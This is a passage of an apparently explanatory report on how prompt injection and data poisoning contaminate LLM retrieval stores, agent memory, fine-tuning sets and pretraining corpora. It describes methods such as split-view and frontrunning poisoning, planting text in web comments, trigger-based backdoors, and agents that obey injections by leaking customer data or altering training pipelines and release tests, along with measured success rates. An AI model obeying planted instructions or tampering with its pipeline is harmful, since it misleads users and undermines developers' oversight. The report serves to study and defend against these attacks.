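# Prompt injection as a route to compromising training data and model pipelines in LLM applications

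## What is prompt injection, and where does an LLM application keep what it reads?

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow instructions that neither the application's developer nor its user authorised. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. If the injection works, the model treats that line as one of its instructions.

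The harm from a prompt injection usually ends with one bad answer or action and doesn't carry over to the next session. But applications keep much of what their models read and write. Companies log conversations, index old documents for models to search, let assistants save notes, and train new models on past transcripts. A persistent store is any place where an application keeps content for later training, retrieval or action. A store, dataset or model that has taken in planted content is contaminated, and one person's message can then affect answers to people who never saw it. Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of content in data that a model will train on or retrieve. It is an older problem than prompt injection, and an attacker can do either without the other.

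### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

An LLM produces text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, then repeating the step. In a chat application, the input includes a system message with the developer's rules, messages from the user, results from tools such as a web search, and the model's own replies. Software called the chat template joins these into a single sequence before they reach the model, adding marker tokens to show where each speaker's part begins. Hugging Face, whose software libraries many developers use to run and train models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that if the template omits the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

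Older systems had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it by separating commands from data. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A standard from the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the user's data apart from the command, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that data and commands can't be separated this way in an LLM, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers may therefore never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

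Developers can train a model to respect an order of authority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources of instructions, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one, and should ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output. "Unauthorised" therefore has a fairly definite meaning, which depends on who wrote the instruction and what authority the application gave them. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, and its score on one test of users trying to override a developer rose from 0.76 to 0.91. The improvement is large, but the training only changes how the model tends to behave, and it still fails some of the time.

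*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation of why role markers fail. The researchers built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model is assigning to each token. To ensure that the probes learned only the effect of the markers, the researchers trained them on identical web text wrapped in the markers of five different roles. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in which the model had reasoned to itself scored 85% as reasoning, and 83% with every marker removed. When the entire conversation was marked as coming from the user, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, because the model was going by how the text sounded. The researchers also examined 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling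 tools) leak data. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that did what the attacker wanted) rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct if the person using the model types it, and indirect if it arrives in a page, file, message or tool result. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get around a chatbot's rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, an attacker can plant instructions somewhere the application will look, without any access to the model. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on applications they had built themselves.

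Their list of delivery methods includes web pages that a search will turn up, emails that an assistant will process, and text that a victim copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chatbot. Pasted text is an awkward case because the user enters it but the attacker wrote it. When tracing where planted content came from, who wrote it matters more than how it reached the application.

Greshake and colleagues also noted early on that an injection could outlast its session if an attacker got the model to copy it into memory. A model in one application, they added, might write the injection into memory that other applications share.

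### One support ticket, six places

Suppose a travel company uses an assistant to draft replies for its support staff. A customer submits a ticket about a refund, which includes a sentence telling the assistant to treat a certain kind of refund as already approved. This is an indirect injection, because the staff are the assistant's users and the customer has no authority over it. If the customer had typed the same sentence in a chat with the assistant, it would have been a direct injection.

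Although the ticket is invented, the system that handles it is ordinary. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-support system at Airbnb that adds past cases to the knowledge base its model draws on. Staff compare pairs of suggested replies while they work, and their judgements are used in periodic retraining. The pilot involved 40 support staff and more than 5,000 cases, and it cut the time between model updates from three months to weeks. The paper reports no attack on the system.

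The application first places the ticket in the prompt, beside the developer's rules and some passages of company policy. If the model follows the planted sentence, it produces one wrong draft, which a member of staff may well catch. The effect ends when the application discards the prompt, and the model itself is unchanged.

The application then saves the ticket and the draft in its conversation log. The injected sentence has no effect while it is stored there, but if the company later has a model summarise the week's tickets, that model will read the sentence in a different prompt and perhaps with different permissions.

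Some of the logged tickets go into a fine-tuning set, a collection of examples for further training. The effect is delayed again, until the next training run. If that run changes the model's behaviour, the change affects everyone who uses the new version, including people whose questions don't involve the original ticket. Airbnb's pipeline screens the examples at this point with a set of rules and an LLM judge (a model that scores or labels other text). The LLM-based filtering removed 34.5% of the examples before the company trained the model that writes replies. Zhao and colleagues designed these filters to catch inconsistent annotations and hallucinations, and did not test them on planted content.

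The company may also add the ticket to a retrieval store, an indexed collection of documents from which the application fetches passages to put in a prompt. When somebody asks a similar question, the application fetches the planted sentence into another customer's case. The sentence stays in the index after that session ends, so this can happen again with later customers.

Agent memory, the notes that an assistant saves and reads again in later sessions, behaves much the same way, except that the assistant may write down the refund rule in its own words, as a fact about company policy. When it reads the note a month later, the note no longer looks like something a customer wrote. The effect persists between sessions, and it spreads if several assistants share the memory.

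The tool call comes last. If the assistant can issue refunds, the injection may cost the company one refund and have no further effect. If the assistant can edit help articles, it may write the false rule into one of them. The effect then spreads, because the article remains stored after the session ends, and other systems will index it and other customers will read it.

The research literature also describes this delay between planting content and its taking effect. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and sorted 284 distinct attacks by where the attacker inserts the content and what triggers it. Of the 57 attacks it classed as prompt injection, 52 took effect when the agent processed the content. Of the 34 that went through memory or retrieval, 31 took effect only when the application later recalled the content. These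 figures count attacks that researchers have described, so they are weak evidence of how often either kind happens to real companies.

### Stored text and model weights

Of the six places, only the fine-tuning set changes the model itself. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on the text in the prompt. The index, the notes and the help article affect behaviour only through the prompt.

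Developers usually adjust the weights in stages:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but is poor at following requests.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chat model, these pair a prompt with the response that the developer wants.
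- Preference training uses preference data, records of which responses people or models rated better. It makes responses like the preferred one more probable relative to responses like the rejected one.

The distinction matters most when someone tries to undo the damage. If the planted ticket sits in a retrieval store, the company can delete it and keep it out of later prompts, though copies or summaries may remain elsewhere. If the company has already trained on the ticket, deleting it from the dataset doesn't change the model, because the weights hold no separate record of it to remove. This is presumably why the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* to keep user-supplied information in a vector database, a common form of retrieval store. Developers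 can then correct the information without retraining the whole model, but this also puts user-written text where a model will read it.

A change to the weights can also stay hidden. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a phrase, a topic or a feature of the task. Without it the model behaves normally, so a test that never includes the trigger will miss the backdoor. A passage planted in an index can also go unnoticed, since it is retrieved only for certain questions, but an investigator can at least search the index and read its contents.

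Terminology in this area is not settled. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) discusses work by Yan and colleagues on "virtual" prompt injection, in which poisoned training data makes a model behave as though its prompt contained an extra instruction. Despite the name, this is a backdoor, because the attacker tampers with the training data and there is no injected text to find when the model is used.

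### Reading an instruction and training on it

When a model reads the refund sentence to answer a request, its weights stay fixed. The sentence is part of the input to one computation, and the danger is that the model acts on it. When a model trains on the sentence, the training software checks how well the model predicted the recorded text and adjusts the weights so that it would predict that text better next time. The model learns to produce similar text in similar contexts. An instruction in the data is also text to predict, and the model does not have to carry it out for training to proceed.

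So an effective injection may make a poor training example. Conversely, many false but polite statements about refund policy could corrupt a training set without containing any instructions.

The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which actually came next. If the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. If it gave it one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6, and the push on the weights is correspondingly stronger. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a common fine-tuning tool, gives the standard form as a sum over all the tokens in a sequence. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, use a version in which prompt and response can count for different amounts. In slightly simplified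 notation:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} w_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is all the tokens before it. The factor w_t sets how much token x_t counts, and N is the number of tokens with nonzero w_t.

In pretraining, w_t is 1 for every token, so the model learns to predict any text planted on a crawled page. In fine-tuning, developers usually set w_t to 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, a practice known as masking. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction-tuning datasets, trained its models this way and, in conversations of several turns, set w_t to 1 only for the assistant's turns. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers mask prompts so that the model learns to answer people rather than imitate their questions, and because training it to predict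 prompt tokens can lead it to memorise prompts.

Because the customer's planted sentence is in the prompt part of the support ticket example, masking keeps it from contributing directly to the loss. It still conditions the response, because x_{<t} includes it, so the model learns which reply should follow a ticket like this one. A stored injection therefore has the most effect on training when a response that obeys it is stored with it. If the assistant obeyed the sentence and the company stored the draft, the example trains the model to obey, and every token of the bad reply counts in full. If the assistant ignored the sentence, the example trains the model slightly to ignore such sentences. A staff member who corrects the draft before sending it also changes what the model learns, provided that the company trains on the corrected version.

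If an assistant offers two drafts for preference data, and only one follows the injected instruction, the effect of training depends on which draft the reviewer or LLM judge marks as better.

Developers mask prompts during training to improve the model, not as a security control, and some have reason to stop. The *TRL documentation* describes masking as an option that developers switch on for conversational data in Hugging Face's training library. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response, using five base models and three datasets. Averaged over five benchmarks, the usual weights of 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response were never the best for any combination of model and dataset. They recommend a low to moderate weight on the prompt. They also found that training on prompts alone often made a base model better at following instructions.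 The study didn't test planted text, so it doesn't estimate the risk, but a company that follows the recommendation would train on its customers' sentences as well as its assistant's replies.

### Three routes from injection to contamination

The idea that prompt injection could reach training data is nearly as old as LLM applications. In *LLM03*, the training data poisoning entry in its 2023 list of risks, OWASP warned that prompt injection "could be an attack vector" for poisoning if a company trains on what its clients type without cleaning and filtering it well enough. OWASP described no case in which this had happened. The entry's 2025 successor keeps a similar scenario, also without a case.

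The OWASP scenario also runs together several mechanisms that require different things of the attacker.

The application stores planted text as it is, for example when a crawler collects a web page or the support system indexes a ticket. No model has to obey the text at this stage, so it makes no difference how well the company's current model resists injection. If the text goes into a retrieval store, it may act as an injection on whichever model reads it later. In a training set, it acts as poisoned data, and its effect depends on how the developer counts its tokens during training.

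**A model obeys an injection and writes something that the application stores.** The output could be a bad draft, a false note in memory, a generated training example or a skewed rating. The attack works only if the model obeys and the output passes any checks before it is stored. But the output need not contain any trace of the instruction, so a filter that scans for commands addressed to a model can miss it if it looks like an ordinary reply about refunds. If that reply goes into a fine-tuning set, it falls in the unmasked part of the example, which the model is trained to produce.

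**An agent follows an injection and changes the pipeline.** It might alter a dataset, a configuration file or the test that a new model must pass before release. The planted text itself need not enter the training data. Whether this can happen depends almost entirely on the agent's permissions. An assistant that drafts replies to customers would have no reason to have access to a training job. A coding agent that maintains the company's training scripts has that access, and it might read the same ticket if someone had attached it to a bug report.

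## Can text planted on public web pages reach pretraining data and change a model?

Developers take most of their pretraining data from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. Planted text can affect a model only if a crawler copies it, it gets through the developer's filters, and its effect on the model's behaviour survives later training. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately.

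### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early researchers on data poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so. The first, split-view poisoning, works on datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, pairs the addresses of about 400 million images with captions, and users download the images themselves. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images to anyone who downloads the dataset later. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

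Frontrunning poisoning works on datasets that copy a site at a predictable time. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and the software that made those snapshots went through the articles in a known order. A false edit made just before the software reached an article would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer reverted it on the live site.

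Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that ten image datasets still pointed to. They served no images from these domains, so they poisoned no public dataset, but in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. They also searched two datasets for signs of earlier split-view poisoning and found none.

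Six of the datasets have since adopted the proposed defence, a cryptographic hash of each file that shows whether the file has changed. The suggested defences against frontrunning are copying articles in random order or waiting long enough for moderators to make corrections.

Both attacks rely on a source that the attacker knows in advance, and such sources make up a small part of a modern text corpus. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open OLMo 3 models. Almost all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and passes through several filters before training.

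### Following a comment into a training corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attack that doesn't depend on any particular site. Many web pages let strangers post comments, and a crawler copies the comments along with the page. They assume an attacker who uses software to post on many sites, much as propagandists already do to reach human readers. This attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's data or code.

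Their method, called HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in the final corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured}, \text{injectable})$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after software reduces the page to plain text and discards menus and other clutter. The text is "not filtered" if the page then passes every check the developer applies.

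For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments in those archived pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The text extractor used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages then passed Dolma 3's filters. The table follows 100,000 crawled pages through the whole process.

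| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The result is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the factors multiply to 0.134% and the results section uses 0.13%.

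After the first row, the rule-based filters remove the most. They reject pages that come from blocked addresses, are an unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. The language filters discard more than half of what remains, and the quality classifier discards about half of the rest. A further step that removes duplicate documents made no difference.

These filters assess each page as a whole, so a short comment hardly affects the result. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Survival also did not improve significantly when the researchers had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters. The filters therefore remove most pages but provide little protection against planted text as such, because a comment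 on a good page gets through with the page.

The first number, 3.4%, is the least certain. Comments on a page show that somebody once posted there, but not that a stranger could do so today, because the site may have closed the thread or may hold new comments for a moderator. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. They acknowledge that 3.4% could be too high because of defences against bots on real sites.

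In a separate count in the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could post only on those pages, and they survived filtering at the same rate as the others, the final estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Requiring an account makes posting harder but not impossible, so the true figure could lie between the two, or below both if moderation is effective.

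Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison slightly overstates the attacker's reach, because it assumes a comment on every suitable page in the crawl and counts a page as poisoned even when only a few dozen of its words are planted. The planted share of tokens would be far smaller.

The estimate also applies to one corpus. Commercial developers run their own crawlers and filters, and mostly don't publish the details.

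### Advertisements and rewriting

An attacker who can't post a comment could try to buy space on the page. Graf and colleagues tested this with programmatic advertising, in which an automated exchange chooses advertisements without the site's owner seeing them first. This route failed. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it. They then revisited 10,000 pages with software that runs the code. Most advertisements appeared, but usually inside a frame that browsers keep separate from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained ordinary text, but advertisers wrote none of it.

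The test did not cover sponsored articles or other material that a site's owner approves. But it shows that text a human visitor can see may never reach a training corpus. It also makes the comment result more informative, because it shows that the same method can produce a negative result.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

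Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Gibberish of the kind used to train a backdoor survived in 1.2% of 257 documents, and text designed to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0% of 310. In the 300 documents that paired a trigger with an unsafe answer, the content of the answer survived in 70.0%, but the trigger survived in 6.7%.

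Rewriting broke most of the backdoors because a backdoor needs its exact trigger, and a model asked for good prose tends to remove meaningless strings. Asking for good prose does not prompt the model to remove a false claim written in fluent English. Developers who rewrite web text for quality therefore also get some protection against backdoors, but much less against propaganda.

### What planted claims do to a model

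To test whether such claims would affect a model once they were in the corpus, Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring one company, mixed 40 of them repeatedly into the training text, and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data scored between 51% and 57%.

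Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, which is roughly 520,000, 5.2 million or 52 million tokens for the largest model and one-twentieth as many for the smallest. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on ordinary chat and safety examples with no planted text, a step called instruction tuning.

The table gives the change in score relative to a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning. The last column shows how much of the effect remained at the highest rate.

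| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | Effect left (at 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 → +1.8 | +9.5 → +5.5 | +18.6 → +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 → +3.1 | +16.0 → +5.3 | +20.1 → +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 → +4.2 | +15.1 → +2.9 | +19.6 → +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 → +1.5 | +17.6 → +2.7 | +20.7 → +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 → +2.3 | +18.7 → +3.3 | +19.0 → +2.6 | 14% |

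The planted claims clearly changed the base models. At the lowest rate, the effect grew with model size, perhaps because larger models trained on more text and therefore on more planted tokens. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect from the larger models. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the two or three points left in the largest model are hard to tell from noise.

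The exchanges behind these numbers looked like chat transcripts with each speaker labelled, so a developer could easily filter them out. Graf and colleagues repeated the test at the highest rate without the labels, to make the text look more like something a person might post. The 1.3-billion-parameter base model shifted by 18.2 points, almost as much as before. After instruction tuning the shift was −0.3 points, so no measurable effect of the most realistic version of the attack remained in the largest model.

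We can't conclude that large models are safe from planted text, because companies deploy models far bigger than 1.3 billion parameters and the trend in the table is not perfectly regular. Some people also build products on base models, where the full effect would remain until they fine-tuned it away.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker has to plant more text as models grow. Researchers had generally assumed so, and described attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. Even a tiny share of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, which made poisoning seem harder as training sets grew.

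The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

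The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a lower probability to a text. They treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as a sign of noticeably degraded writing, and the rises they recorded exceeded 200.

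Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The trigger's rarity may also matter. Ordinary web pages don't contain it, so even a large amount of added clean text does little to teach the model a different response to it. Clean text is more likely to counteract planted claims about Boeing and Airbus, because people discuss those companies constantly.

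The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings. In the first, the researchers resumed training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

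The researchers acknowledge several limits to the study. Gibberish and language switching are simple behaviours, and a backdoor that made an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation might need more examples. When the researchers continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had introduced it. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the instruction tuning and safety training that a real chatbot goes through.

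Graf and colleagues combine this result with their own. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 planted pages into it, which automated software could manage. Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments.

The two numbers aren't closely comparable, though the arithmetic is right. The planted documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. Souly and colleagues also put their documents directly into the training data, and the rewriting test removed almost all of the kind of gibberish those documents contained. The comparison with backdoors doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to spread a claim. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was 520,000 tokens, or around 10,000 comments at 50 tokens each. At a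 success rate of 0.13% per attempt, placing that many comments would take over seven million attempts, and instruction tuning mostly erased the effect.

### Does the effect last?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted behaviours survive later training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were planted. They then fine-tuned the models as chatbots and applied direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training.

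The researchers planted four behaviours, one per model. Three were tied to a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the contents of the prompt (which could leak private instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth was a general preference for one product, or one false fact, over its alternative.

The gibberish backdoor was the most persistent. After all the later training, some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and the effect persisted even when only 0.001% of the data, a million tokens, was planted. The prompt-leaking backdoor and the planted preferences also survived at the 0.1% rate, but the backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not. Models with that backdoor often wrote incoherent text in response to the trigger, but a safety classifier rated them no more harmful than clean models.

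This last result differs from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, who installed backdoors by fine-tuning finished models and found that safety training failed to remove them. Zhang and colleagues do not resolve the disagreement. Their models were trained on only about 5% of the text in a full OLMo training run, and may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer.

The 2024 findings on planted claims are more worrying than those of Graf and colleagues in 2026. In the 2024 study, planted preferences survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while in the 2026 study they nearly disappeared at 1.3 billion. The experiments differ in the format of the planted text, the claims, and the data used for later training, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results. Neither study used as much post-training as a commercial chatbot receives.

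Zhang and colleagues also argued that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a corpus. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that frontrunning could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues multiplied that by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data for the original OLMo models, which gives a little under 0.3%. The calculation is based on an earlier corpus, and it assumes that one attacker edits every vulnerable article and that filters remove nothing.

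### Injections that crawlers already collect

The experiments so far concern text written to change a model through training. An ordinary prompt injection is written for a model that is reading the page now, and in a training corpus it is only more text to predict. A backdoor document shows the trigger together with the behaviour, whereas a crawled injection usually contains only a command, with no example of a model carrying it out. There is therefore much less reason to expect that training on the injection would make a model follow the command. If the injection also makes a claim, such as that a product is the best of its kind, that claim could affect the model as any other planted claim would.

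In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted prompt injections already in Common Crawl's web archive. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news stories. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true number is higher, because a search for known phrases could miss disguised wording or other languages.

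Only 220 of these injections came from comments and other user posts. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, and most of the rest were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements. The attack that Graf and colleagues modelled, in which strangers plant text through comment boxes, was therefore rare in this crawl, at least as recognisable injections. A planted comment that merely praised a company would not have matched any of the search phrases.

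Text extraction would also have excluded many of the injections before training. Operators had put 5,408 of them in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before a page, and others in code comments or metadata. When Khodayari and colleagues added results from two more search services, for a total of 15,387 injections, about 70% were in places that a browser never displays. Many of the rest were in ordinary page elements but hidden by tiny type or by text the same colour as the background. These are more likely to reach a corpus, because they look like any other text once software has removed the formatting.

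More than half of the injections were meant to disrupt the system reading the page, often by asking for meaningless output. About 4,100 asserted copyright or privacy rights, for instance by forbidding AI companies to train on the page. About 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors, about 1,500 promoted a product, source or person, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

The injections were also repetitive, with one template accounting for 3,504 of the 15,387. Comparing that count with the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor would be misleading, because those documents contained examples of the behaviour they were meant to teach.

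Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections. When the models received plain text, they followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time. This rate measures the immediate risk to an application that browses the web. The researchers did not train any models on the pages, so they did not measure what the same pages would do in a training set.

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, 2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Most of the matches were harmless, many of them research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. The malicious injections looked like experiments or pranks, with little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers have published. Their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be from a very small base.

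### Reported cases and campaigns

Evidence that jailbreak or injection text posted online has changed a real model is anecdotal. Lakera, an AI security company, describes a January 2025 case called "Basilisk Venom", in which hidden prompts in GitHub code comments reportedly poisoned a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on that code. Lakera is retelling other people's findings, and the case involves fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The case warrants investigation, but it doesn't establish that public jailbreak text has altered a widely used model.

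Other stories described as training-data poisoning probably involve web search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, with the writer in first place. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Developers don't usually collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through search. If so, the page never changed the models' weights, and the false ranking could disappear from their answers once the page was removed.

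The Reddit group r/poison, which formed in January 2026, discusses ways to corrupt AI systems. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was a false report by the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which the article attributes to such groups. A search summary draws on pages it has just retrieved, so the episode is not evidence that a model learned the claim in training.

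Poison Fountain, which also began in January 2026, targets model training. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project's organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They ask website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code containing subtle errors. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, says that five people are involved, some of them employees of large American AI companies, and that the idea came largely from the finding that a small number of documents can be enough to poison a model.

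That finding supports the campaign less than its organisers suppose. Souly and colleagues taught models one narrow response to one rare phrase, and the models behaved normally without it. Faulty code with no trigger has to compete with all the working code in the corpus, and 250 bad files may make no difference to a model trained on millions of good ones. When Landymore wrote about a week after the launch, nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the material.

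## Can an injection met while training examples are being generated end up in a model's weights?

Text planted on the web has to get past a crawler and several filters to enter pretraining data, where it is mixed with billions of ordinary documents. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and other models now write a large share of their content. A developer runs a capable model, the teacher, on many tasks, keeps the results that look good, and trains a cheaper model, the student, to produce similar outputs. If the teacher reads web pages or tool results during these tasks, it can encounter an injection. If it follows the injection, it writes a bad training example without the attacker needing access to the dataset.

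In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this route, which they call environment poisoning. They followed it from an injected page or tool to the behaviour of the trained student model.

### How an agent's work becomes training data

A trajectory is the record of what an agent observed and did during a task. For a web agent, each step pairs a text version of the page with the action the agent took, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box. Paying people to record these steps is expensive, so developers have models produce them.

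For their web experiment, Boisvert and colleagues followed an existing method called NNetNav, which uses the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, in three roles:

1. Hundreds of explorers, each prompted with a different personality, wander around websites for up to 40 steps. They have no assigned task.
2. After every four steps, a labeller reads a summary of what the explorer has done and writes a goal that would account for it, such as finding the details of an order.
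3. A ranker scores how well the steps fit the goal, and the pipeline keeps only the trajectories with high scores.

The student then learns to predict the teacher's action from the goal and the page. A contaminated trajectory has to get past both the labeller and the ranker, which are LLM judges. But the labeller writes the goal afterwards to fit whatever the explorer did, so there is no preset task for a strange action to conflict with.

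The second experiment used τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service desk where an agent looks up customers and changes their orders through software tools. For their basic τ-Bench dataset, the researchers kept only trajectories in which the agent completed the customer's request. This filter removes failed attempts, but it keeps a trajectory in which the agent leaks the customer's address and then changes the order correctly.

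### Injecting the teacher

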